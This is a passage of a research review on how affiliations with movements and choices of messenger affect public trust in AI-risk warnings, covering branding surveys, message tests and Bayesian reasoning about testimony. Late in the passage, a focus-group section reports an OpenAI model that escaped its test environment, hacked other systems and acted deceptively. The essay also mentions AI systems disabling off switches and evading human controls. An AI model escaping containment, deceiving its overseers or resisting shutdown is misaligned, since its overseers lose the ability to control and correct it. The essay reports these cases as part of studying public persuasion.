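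In the most useful of the experiments, people read an appeal for greener living from one of three writers. The first was a stereotypical environmentalist who held rallies outside laboratories, the second was an environmentalist who organised social events to raise money, and the third had a profile that didn't mention activism. According to a passage quoted in Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists*, the stereotypical environmentalist motivated readers to change their behaviour less than either of the others did. The second writer was also an environmentalist, so membership in the movement alone can't explain why the first did worse.

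The University of Toronto's *Haters*, a news item about the research, gives the sample for the environmental work as 140 Americans. Dividing them among three authors leaves about 47 people for each. A comparison between groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for a short profile. Small experiments miss most weaker effects, and those they do detect tend to look bigger than they are. The direction of Bashir's result is believable, but its size is too uncertain for a campaigner to rely on.

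Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel found in 2023 that stereotypes of activists vary with the kind of activist and can be positive. They suggest that movement leaders could use the positive ones.

### Disliking the solution

People sometimes reject a warning because of what they would have to do about it. Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed in *Solution Aversion* that many American conservatives doubt climate science mainly because they dislike the usual remedies, and tested the idea in four studies.

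In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, and then evaluated a policy response. When the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, such as through innovative green technology, 55% did. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that the policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs. But in an experiment on violent burglary, liberals who favoured gun control were also more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

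Each experiment had 120 to 188 participants, only some of whom were Republicans. If 40 Republicans read each version of the climate text, which is probably an overestimate, the 95% confidence interval for the 33-point gap would run from about 13 to 53 points. The researchers also wanted larger samples.

Bigger surveys show the same pattern but can't establish its cause. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Americans who believed in climate change were more likely to support climate policy, and that the link was stronger among the 433 Republicans in their sample than among the 458 Democrats. They point out that dislike of the policies might reduce belief in the problem, or doubt about the problem might reduce support for the policies. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the solution aversion response to climate science* quotes the journalist Chris Mooney, who warned against assuming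 that praise for free-market green technology would end the partisan divide. A paragraph read in an experiment has little competition, but outside the experiment Republicans had already heard years of argument about carbon taxes.

Solution aversion makes an association effect harder to measure. If people trust a warning about AI less after learning that the speaker is an effective altruist, they may distrust effective altruists, or they may assume the speaker wants heavy regulation, which they dislike. An experimenter can separate these explanations by stating the proposed policy in every version of the text, so that readers don't have to guess it from the speaker's affiliation.

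### Radical factions and their effect on moderates

A movement's extreme wing might frighten people away from its moderates, or it might make the moderates look sensible. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested both possibilities in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. In each, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement that was either moderate or radical.

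The moderate group gained support when the other group was radical. The moderate group seemed less extreme by comparison, and participants identified with it more. Radical tactics, such as destroying property or using violence, produced this effect, but a radical agenda alone did not.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in 2024, after the British group Just Stop Oil had blocked a motorway. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because awareness of the protests was not randomly assigned, but it suggests that the contrast can also affect people's views when they learn about the groups from real news.

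The radicals themselves may still lose support. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest tactics reduced support for the movements that used them. An AI safety organisation can therefore gain from the presence of a more extreme group only if the audience sees the two as separate. If people think of everyone who worries about AI as one movement, they also blame the moderates for the radicals' tactics.

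### Utilitarian reasoning and trust

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. A strict utilitarian would push him, because one death is better than five. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (2016), Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett tested how people judge someone who gives that answer. Over five studies, participants considered people who refused to push the man more moral and more trustworthy. Participants also trusted these people with more money in economic games, so the preference affected behavior as well as questionnaire answers.

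*The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) separates two attitudes that utilitarians can hold for the same reason: "instrumental harm", a willingness to harm some people in order to save more, and "impartial beneficence", equal concern for everyone's welfare. Effective altruists are better known for impartial beneficence, such as giving to distant strangers, than for instrumental harm. Across four studies with 2,086 participants, instrumental harm clearly reduced trust. Impartial beneficence had a weaker effect that depended on the person's role. People preferred a friend or spouse who put those close to them first, but had no such preference for a political leader.

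A much larger study during the COVID-19 pandemic found the same distinction. Everett and colleagues (2021) asked 23,929 people in 22 countries about leaders who took different positions on pandemic dilemmas. People trusted leaders less for endorsing instrumental harm, such as giving scarce treatment to the patients most likely to recover, and more for endorsing impartial beneficence, such as sending medicine abroad.

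Saying that a stranger's child matters as much as one's own may therefore not hurt a speaker's public reputation. Remarks like Yudkowsky's answer about how many people may be allowed to die to prevent AGI, which concerns instrumental harm on an enormous scale, are more likely to do so.

### How much a listener should discount a warning

These experiments don't show how much trust a listener should lose on learning of a speaker's affiliation. Some loss can be rational, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the amount.

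A listener might think a claim about AI has a 10% chance of being true. If a source has an 80% chance of issuing a warning when the claim is true and a 20% chance when it is false, hearing the warning should raise the listener's belief to about 31%. Out of 100 such claims, ten would be true, and the source would warn about eight of them. It would also warn about 18 of the 90 false claims, so eight of its 26 warnings would be correct.

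The listener then learns that the source belongs to a group that worries about AI whatever the evidence, and decides that the source would warn with probability 0.6 even if the claim were false. By that estimate, the source would warn about 54 of the 90 false claims, and only 8 of its 62 warnings would be correct. The warning is now much weaker evidence, and raises the listener's belief only to about 13%.

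A warning is stronger evidence when it comes from a source that rarely gives one. Suppose someone would issue a warning with probability 0.4 if a claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. Their warning should raise a listener's belief in the claim from 10% to about 47%, even though this person misses more than half of the true dangers. This is one reason to take notice when an AI executive with money at stake says the product could be dangerous, provided the listener doesn't suspect that the warning is itself good for business. Cohen found a similar effect without looking for it. Students of all political leanings rated a plan more highly when it went against its supporters' usual position. With Republican backing, the generous plan scored 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70.

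No matter how biased the source is, its warning shouldn't lower the listener's estimate below the original 10% unless the source is more likely to warn when the claim is false than when it is true. If people in an experiment worry less after hearing an effective altruist's warning than people who heard no warning, discounting the source for bias is a poor explanation. Those who heard the warning are more likely to be reacting against the group or the policy they connect with it.

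All of these numbers concern testimony, where the listener's only evidence is that somebody said something. They do not apply to the strength of an argument, which the listener can check without trusting the speaker, or to direct evidence. When an AI system disables its own off switch in a test that outsiders can repeat, the tester's opinion of transhumanism does not change the result. Outsiders who can't repeat the test have to rely on the tester's report, and it is reasonable for them to discount it somewhat.

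People seem to manage this distinction better than Cohen's students did. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand showed Americans 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position affected their opinions, but it did not meaningfully reduce the effect of the arguments. Rand's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* concludes that partisans treated the leader's position and the arguments as "separate pieces of evidence" and combined them. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced the main results, which held up under several further checks. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but they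 did not repeat the experiment on new people.

Cohen's job-training study is compatible with this one. The students who read that Democrats opposed the programme had to imagine what the jobs would be like, and their party influenced what they imagined. A message with specific arguments and evidence leaves readers less to imagine.

### Which results carry over to AI risk

Solution aversion probably applies best to AI risk, because it requires only an opinion about regulation, which most people who follow politics already have, and not one about effective altruism or transhumanism. Even if the speaker has no connection to any of the movements, a conservative who hears about dangerous AI together with a proposal for a new federal agency may well doubt the danger more than one who hears about it together with a prize for better safety engineering.

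Party cues should also affect opinions on AI policy, perhaps strongly, since they have the most influence on unfamiliar policies. But the cue has to come from a party. Most people hold no fixed view of effective altruism, so Republicans and Democrats can't tell from the name alone which side to take. The name can become a party cue once a president or a party's leading politicians use it to attack the movement. The effect should then be greatest among committed partisans who know little about the policy. Cohen's numbers are a poor guide to the size of this effect. Bullock's are better, but they come from health care, where Americans have known for decades what each party wants.

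The results on utilitarian reasoning apply when the audience hears the reasoning. Someone who has never heard the word "longtermist" can still recoil from a person who would accept billions of deaths for the sake of future generations. That listener would learn nothing about instrumental harm from the label alone, and hearing the movement described as people who give a tenth of their income to charity might even raise trust.

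In experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, a faction's radical tactics made moderates in the same movement look more moderate, but a radical agenda did not help them. AI campaigners who blockade an office could therefore make a policy institute look moderate. Most of the people whom opponents call doomers are radical in their beliefs and demands rather than their tactics, so they may not have the same effect.

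Bashir's findings apply least to AI safety. Her participants already had a picture of the typical environmentalist, but few people have one of the typical extropian, so a critic who wants to use that stereotype against AI safety must first teach it to the public. People do have a picture of the angry protester, so a speaker who behaves like one may be less persuasive whatever the cause.

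## Experiments on the names: longtermism, effective altruism and AI safety

Critics who call AI safety a longtermist or effective altruist project seem to expect those names to put people off. Effective altruists had long argued about which label to use in public, with almost no data. In November 2024, Rethink Priorities, a think tank that also runs the effective altruism movement's own survey, published three pilot studies of how the public responds to the names. These seem to be the closest anyone has come to testing how people respond to a cause such as AI safety when it is presented without the movement behind it.

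In each study, people rated how much they liked something on a seven-point scale, from "Dislike a great deal" to "Like a great deal". Rethink Priorities weighted the answers to match the adult population in age, education, politics and several other characteristics.

### Names with and without descriptions

In one study, Rethink Priorities randomly divided about 2,100 US adults into three groups. One group saw only names, another saw only descriptions of what the names stand for, and the third saw both. The names were effective altruism, effective giving, high impact giving, existential risk reduction, global catastrophic risk reduction, existential security, global priorities research, longtermism and "positive action". The researchers included "positive action" for comparison because hardly anyone would object to it.

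None of the descriptions mentioned AI. Effective altruism was described as finding "the best ways to help others", often through research into charities and careers. Longtermism was described as the view that "a key moral priority of our time" is to improve a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". Existential risk reduction and global catastrophic risk reduction had the same description, a field that tries to reduce dangers like pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and "dangerous technological developments".

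People who saw names alone mostly gave lower ratings than people who saw descriptions, largely because more of them chose the neutral answer. They probably didn't know what many of the phrases meant, and had been told they didn't need to have heard of them. "Effective giving", "high impact giving" and "positive action" were rated about as highly alone as with a description, perhaps because their meaning is easier to guess. People liked the name "global catastrophic risk reduction" almost as much as "effective giving" and "high impact giving", but rated "existential security" fairly low and "longtermism" particularly low.

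Adding a description raised ratings for almost everything except longtermism, which did badly in all three groups. When asked to choose among the items, people picked longtermism least often as their favourite and most often as their least favourite. The group that read only the description never saw the word, so the name can't be the whole problem and a new name probably wouldn't solve it. Rethink Priorities suggests that an "ism" may sound like an ideology. It also points out that the description was abstract and explicit about a very distant future, while the one for catastrophic risk listed concrete dangers. Of these two explanations, only the second can apply to the people who never saw the name.

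The cleanest test of a name comes from names that shared a description. Among people who saw both a name and a description, the text about pandemics and asteroids appeared at random under either "existential risk reduction" or "global catastrophic risk reduction", so any difference in ratings would have come from the name. Rethink Priorities draws no contrast between the two in its discussion. It tested "effective giving" and "high impact giving" the same way and describes them as performing alike. The study could easily have missed a small difference, because each person who read descriptions rated only five items.

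These results suggest that many Americans in 2024 had no strong feelings about the phrase "effective altruism". But people gave these answers two years before officials began using the phrase as an insult, so the experiment might have a different result now. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) covers the separate question of how many people had heard of the phrase, using a survey of about 5,600 US adults.

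### AI safety and effective altruism compared in the UK

The study most relevant to AI compared specific causes with general movements. About 1,200 UK adults rated effective altruism, effective giving, longtermism, global catastrophic risk reduction, AI safety, pandemic preparedness and climate change action, each with a name and a description. The market page *Would UK respondents like “effective giving” or “AI safety” more?* gives the wording for AI safety as "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation."

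AI safety scored 6.00 on average, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, and pandemic preparedness about the same. Effective giving scored 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Effective altruism did about as well as effective giving, or slightly better, so it scored at most about a third of a point below AI safety. Rethink Priorities estimates that 61% of people would rate AI safety above effective giving and 78% would rate it above longtermism, where 50% would mean no preference. People were also most interested in learning more about global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety, and least interested in longtermism.

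Even longtermism scored above the neutral point of 4, so people on average liked it slightly. Effective altruism was popular, which is evidence against the idea that the name alone repels the British public. The results still support Rethink Priorities' tentative advice to promote AI safety or pandemic preparedness directly instead of through longtermism.

These experiments don't show that AI safety did better *because* it appeared without a movement, since the descriptions gave people quite different things to approve of. Hardly anyone wants advanced AI to be unsafe, and the description of AI safety didn't include extinction or the sacrifices safety might require. But to like longtermism, people had to accept a claim about what matters most. Global catastrophic risk reduction is also a poor stand-in for AI risk, since someone could give it a 7 while thinking only of pandemics and nuclear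 war.

Each person also rated all seven items, which encourages comparison. Someone who has just approved of preparing for pandemics may rate concern for people living thousands of years from now lower than someone who reads about longtermism alone would. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this and says that estimating how many people would be interested in each item would require showing each person only one.

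### Mentioning extinction

In the remaining study, about 1,400 US adults read short descriptions of eight causes without their names. For each cause, they were randomly shown either a moderate version or one the researchers expected to be more controversial. They then rated how much they would like "a movement that promotes giving resources to this area".

The moderate version for AI was the same sentence about research and regulation that British respondents read. The controversial version described work to prevent "possible threats from advanced artificial intelligence" and added that these "could threaten the extinction of humanity". About 700 people read each version.

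The controversial versions generally did worse, but the size of the gap varied widely by cause. Rethink Priorities reports large differences for factory farming and digital sentience, and little or no difference for climate change and pandemic preparedness. It puts AI risk in neither group, so the controversial wording presumably made a moderate difference at most. Any drop for AI risk can't be attributed entirely to the mention of extinction, because the controversial version also left out research and regulation. That omission may have put off readers who would have been reassured by a proposed remedy, but pleased readers who dislike regulation.

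Responses to the pandemic descriptions suggest that mentioning the end of humanity doesn't always put people off. The controversial version mentioned man-made diseases that "could threaten the destruction of humanity", and people liked it about as much as a version about stronger health systems. Rethink Priorities thinks COVID-19 may have made such language sound less alarmist. If that is right, similar language about AI could become more acceptable as people see more evidence of what AI systems can do.

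Digital sentience, the idea that AI systems might have experiences, was the cause closest to transhumanist ideas about artificial minds. It did poorly in both versions, although many people gave neutral answers. Women rated the controversial version, about the wellbeing of future "digital minds", substantially lower than men did. People might therefore think less of an AI safety organisation if they learned that it also worries about the welfare of AI systems, but the study didn't test whether dislike of one cause spreads to another.

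Democrats liked every cause more than Republicans did, especially climate change, even though the descriptions named no party or existing movement. A gap between the parties in a poll about AI is therefore weak evidence that an association with effective altruism caused it.

The researchers caution that with their samples they can reliably detect only fairly large differences. If people had answered yes or no, two groups of 700 would have given an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 50% to about 42%. Ratings on a seven-point scale carry more information than yes-or-no answers, but weighting the answers loses some of it. The researchers would probably miss an association effect of two or three percentage points, which could matter in a close vote.

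### What forecasters expected

Before publishing the results, Rethink Priorities invited people to bet on six of them with play money on Manifold, a prediction-market site. The percentages below are the chances traders gave the answer they thought most likely.

| Question | Traders' favourite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK: like effective giving or AI safety more? | Effective giving (72%) | AI safety |
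| UK: like effective altruism or global catastrophic risk reduction more? | Effective altruism (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| UK: like effective giving or pandemic preparedness more? | Effective giving (62%) | Pandemic preparedness |
| UK: rather learn about AI safety or pandemic preparedness? | Pandemic preparedness (67%) | AI safety |
| US: like the name "existential security" or "global catastrophic risk reduction" more? | Global catastrophic risk reduction (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
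| US: like the name "longtermism" or "existential risk reduction" more? | Existential risk reduction (70%) | Existential risk reduction |

Traders got four of the six wrong. In three of those, they expected the British to prefer effective giving or effective altruism to work on particular dangers. One trader who bet on effective giving thought the description of AI safety sounded like "pumping more money into AI" and would be less popular because it didn't mention job security.

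The score is weaker evidence against the traders than it looks. If their percentages had been accurate, they would have got about four right on average but, assuming the questions were independent, two or fewer about 9% of the time. Rethink Priorities also chose the questions after seeing the results, and used only differences it knew were statistically significant. The markets are a reason to test a label before adopting it, but they can't be used to estimate how often people in general misjudge public opinion.

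### Liking a name and accepting an argument

A voter who rates AI safety 6 out of 7 may believe that AI could kill everyone, or may just think that AI, like lifts, should be safe. Another voter might rate longtermism 2 out of 7 because the distant future seems too remote to plan for, but could still accept every prediction in the basic argument for AI risk.

None of the three studies measured how likely participants thought an AI catastrophe was or whether they would support a particular law. No participant read an argument about AI from a speaker identified as an effective altruist or a transhumanist. Because Rethink Priorities tested only names and short descriptions, it warns that some longtermist arguments might be received better than arguments about catastrophic risk.

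What people do can also differ from what they like. In 2014, HEA, an effective altruism group at Harvard, presented students with different kinds of charity and counted how many signed up for its emails. Global poverty charities brought in significantly more sign-ups than charities working on existential risk or on promoting effective altruism itself. Ten years later, British adults liked global catastrophic risk reduction more than effective giving. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different decades and very different people. But an organisation that wants recruits should measure how many people join.

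An experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested acceptance, though on another subject. They had 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception discuss it with ChatGPT over three rounds. Some first read a short message describing the chatbot as biased against their political party. This message reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28% compared with a neutral message, and its readers pushed back more.

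This seems to conflict with Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's finding that arguments lost little force when a party leader disagreed with them. The results may differ because an accusation of bias gives people a reason to distrust the source of an argument and look for tricks, while a leader's disagreement does not. Calling effective altruists enemies of the nation is more like an accusation of bias than a disagreement. If a similar accusation had a similar effect on a warning about AI, the warning would keep nearly three quarters of its persuasive power. This is a guess, because people may respond differently to a chatbot that corrects their economics than to a person who warns them about extinction.

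### Later studies and the word "transhumanism"

Rethink Priorities followed up its pilots with two experiments on the wording of the effective altruism website. In the first (Moss 2025, *Framing EA*), 1,453 US adults gave lower ratings to taglines containing "doing good better", the title of MacAskill's 2015 book. In the second, 1,006 people rated pairs of taglines that were identical except for that phrase. "A framework for doing the most good" attracted considerably more support, and more interest in the movement, than "A framework for doing good better".

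The experiments affect how to interpret the earlier results, although they weren't about AI. Both taglines describe the same movement and mean nearly the same thing, so a preference for one can't come from dislike of a group. People may likewise prefer "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "existential security" merely because it is clearer or sounds better, so a label's unpopularity is not by itself evidence of an association effect.

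The researchers have ties to the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy, its main funder, recommended $88,240 for the branding experiments, and the Centre for Effective Altruism worked with them on the website taglines. *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, the project's fundraising page on Manifund, lists both organisations among the team's clients and puts private commissions at more than 80% of its projects. These ties give the researchers a motive to find labels that work, but no obvious motive to report that longtermism is unpopular or that a founder's slogan performs badly. The private work is a bigger worry, because outsiders can't tell whether unpublished tests found the same things.

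The team's next studies should address AI more directly. Moss has described work comparing effective altruist and AI framings, including which people each would recruit, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The comparison may show more about who joins a movement than about whether voters believe its warnings.

No published experiment seems to have tested how the word "transhumanism" changes people's response to a message. The word might have little effect without an explanation, since *Human enhancement and personality*, a 2022 study of attitudes to enhancement, describes the movement as one that may not yet be well known to the general population. More is known about how people respond to the technologies that transhumanists want. In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues gave 5,556 Americans descriptions of hypothetical technologies whose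 purpose, risks and other features varied at random. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The demand for human enhancement technologies* (2026), reports that about 53% would adopt the technology they read about. Presenting it as an enhancement instead of a way to restore normal function lowered that share by about five percentage points, as much as severe side effects did. About 28% would refuse whatever the benefit.

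A speaker known to favour human enhancement would face some listeners who firmly reject it and many who would try it themselves. An experimenter would have to give both groups the speaker's warning about AI to find out whether the speaker's support for enhancement changes how either group judges the warning.

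## Experiments on AI risk messages and the people who deliver them

Gebru and Torres complain that talk of extinction helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm their products do now. If warnings about extinction crowd out other worries, people who read them should become less concerned about biased algorithms or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with preregistered hypotheses. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US.

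### Extinction warnings and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about existential risks from AI, another only about immediate risks and the third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across the three groups. Across the three experiments, they asked people what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter if it happened.

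The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines thought AI was slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did.

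One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses. When the question was repeated in the third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 0.4). Averaging the two results gives a fall of roughly 0.15 points, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

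Participants in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. But even if readers can worry about both, a foundation can't spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, points out that these experiments leave open whether extinction warnings redirect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics who argue that the warnings distract in this way need evidence about budgets and agendas, which a survey of newspaper readers can't provide.

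### Which messages make people want to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State collaborated on the work, and the test ran on 20 and 21 October 2025.

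The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mostly because of Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

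This method can only rank messages against each other. One theme has to rank last, even if all 18 messages would have moved people to act. Every participant read at least one message, so the test can't show whether a message about extinction makes people more likely to sign a petition than no message at all.

Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower its average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message, in which someone describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked its other messages as best about as often as worst. A different writer's messages about extinction might also have scored higher, though probably not as high as the messages about jobs.

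Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why extinction messages are weak: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The message test didn't measure any of these. The first reason fits the results badly, since messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind and did better than those about existential risk. Messages about children did better still, even though people in the focus groups kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The third reason is more convincing, because almost anyone can picture a child in trouble or a lost job.

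None of these reasons involves effective altruism or transhumanism. If an extinction message fails because of its subject, a campaigner could easily blame the movement behind it instead. The movement may still have contributed by choosing that subject. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but they suspect that people in AI safety are unusual in responding this way. If they are right, people in AI safety have been writing for readers like themselves.

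### A British trial with a real petition

In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. The lab's director of research is Markus Ostarek, of the Just Stop Oil study. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

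The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the index to the harm whose message worked best. If so, a score of 14 means that the extinction message did far worse than the environmental one, but it doesn't show that the message moved almost nobody. The two studies agree about extinction, but they can't show which message works best because the American test had no environmental theme.

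Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This may help explain the result, because people can be angry with a data centre's owner, but it is harder to know whom to blame for a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

The lab has studied climate campaigns for years. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the page where the lab sought money for its message experiments, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent donors and mentions that its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion. Given these ties, another team should repeat the trial before campaigners put much weight on the finding that environmental harms ranked first. The finding that extinction ranked last is safer to rely on, since a quite different team in another country found the same thing.

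### Why these results do not contradict each other

Extinction headlines worked for Hoes and Gilardi and failed for Trippenbach and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had read about extinction with people who had read nothing, and measured what they believed about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction with other subjects, and measured what would get people to act. Reading about extinction can make someone think AI is more dangerous, but that person may still be more willing to write to a representative about a call centre replacing its staff with AI than about extinction.

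The two studies agree where they overlap. Hoes and Gilardi's participants already thought present harms more likely than existential ones, and a year later other Americans found messages about jobs and children more compelling.

Which study is more useful to a campaigner depends on the decision they face. An organisation that can afford only one leaflet and wants signatures should probably write about a risk that affects its readers directly. An organisation that already warns about extinction, and worries that this undermines other people's work on algorithmic bias, can find some reassurance in Hoes and Gilardi.

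### Warnings from AI executives and an account of a real incident

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious varied both the subject of its messages and whom listeners were asked to trust. It ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel from moment to moment. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The memo names no client or funder and gives no group sizes or dial scores.

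The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped from its closed test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Conservatives as well as liberals now found catastrophic risk plausible.

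Nothing in the memo suggests that anyone in the groups was thinking about these movements, so the conservatives' first reaction isn't good evidence of an association effect, even though Torres counts both Musk and Altman as "TESCREALists". A simple party cue doesn't explain the reaction well either, because Musk helped finance Trump's 2024 campaign, which should have given him some credibility with conservatives. The groups heard all three names together, so the test can't show whether one of them spoiled the effect of the others.

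Ordinary distrust of the industry is a more likely explanation. In a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. A Quinnipiac poll also found distrust of AI company leaders. Such distrust alone doesn't explain why liberals were easier to convince, unless conservatives distrusted these three men more.

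Many people seem to discount what government and technology leaders say about AI, whether it is a warning or a reassurance. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) asked 2,716 Americans whether they trusted the statement by such leaders that AI will not cause widespread job losses. Only 26% trusted it, and 67% distrusted it.

Engagious credits the incident with "a sizable persuasive effect", but its design can't establish this. The message changed between two rounds held two to three weeks apart, so other news about AI in that time could also have affected the results. Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. People in focus groups also influence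 one another, so one horrified participant can sway the others.

The story still probably made a difference. Most participants first heard of the incident in the session, so earlier news coverage can't have persuaded them. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to one of the two scripts on the same day, under otherwise identical conditions.

The dial tests also suggest that campaigners may not need to convince people of catastrophic risks to win support for AI policies. In the first round, people supported six policies whether or not they worried about such risks. The policies Engagious recommends include government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives accepted such specific measures more readily than "more regulation", which they associated with bureaucracy. This is roughly what solution aversion would predict, so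 proposing specific measures might help more than finding a better spokesman.

### Why an incident can persuade when an expert cannot

People in the second round learned of an AI system's escape through a script that strangers had written, so they relied on testimony as much as people in the first round did. But believing an executive's prediction requires trusting both his honesty and his judgement of a future nobody has seen, while believing that an incident happened requires trusting only the speaker's honesty. A sceptic can also quickly look up the incident, and a false account is harder to sustain because the company, the victims and independent reporters have different interests.

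An incident can also be evidence for a particular premise of the AI risk argument. Premise 3 of the version set out earlier predicts that a system with unintended goals will tend to avoid shutdown and acquire resources. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced systems will often get around human controls. She also thinks the chance of an incident like this one by now is 50% if that is true and 5% if it is false. Learning of the incident should then raise her belief from 10% to about 53%. The biased source's warning in the earlier example raised it only to 13%, because the source would probably have issued a warning either way.

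The result depends heavily on how surprising the incident is. If the listener thinks careless testing would have a 25% chance of producing such an incident even when AI systems are generally controllable, her belief should rise only to about 18%. Engineers who know the details of the test may disagree about that chance, and their disagreement matters more than how frightening the story is.

The later premises need other evidence. An escape does not show that people would fail to stop a much more capable system, or that such a system would kill everyone. People found out about this escape, which is some evidence that they can detect at least the clumsier attempts. A single case also doesn't show how often escapes happen, and the rate matters because one escape in ten tests would be alarming, while one in a million might only call for better security.

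Campaigners naturally pick the most alarming incident, and listeners tend to overlook that it was selected. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They say vivid stories of present harm are useful regardless of how common the harm is. That may be sound advice for getting attention, but an audience persuaded this way could end up believing more than the incident supports.

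Vividness may matter more than truth. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a test of several stories about AI. The most compelling was a hypothetical story about the future with an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, while the others came from real news reports. The incident in Engagious' second script was real, but the groups may have responded mainly because it was a good story.

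After hearing about the incident, focus group participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. They still took the risk more seriously than the first groups had, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood before they could use it as an objection. Trippenbach and colleagues, by contrast, fear that such films make AI takeover seem unserious.

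### Scientists and journalists as messengers

Randomised evidence about messengers is scarcer, and the best of it concerns AI's environmental effects rather than extinction risk. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans short texts about AI and the environment. Some were positive, for example about saving energy in buildings, and others were negative, about the electricity AI consumes. They attributed each text to either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read nothing.

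The scale for beliefs about AI's environmental impact ran from -100 to 100, and the control group averaged 8.5. The changes below are relative to that group.

| Text | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | -28.4 | -30.4 |

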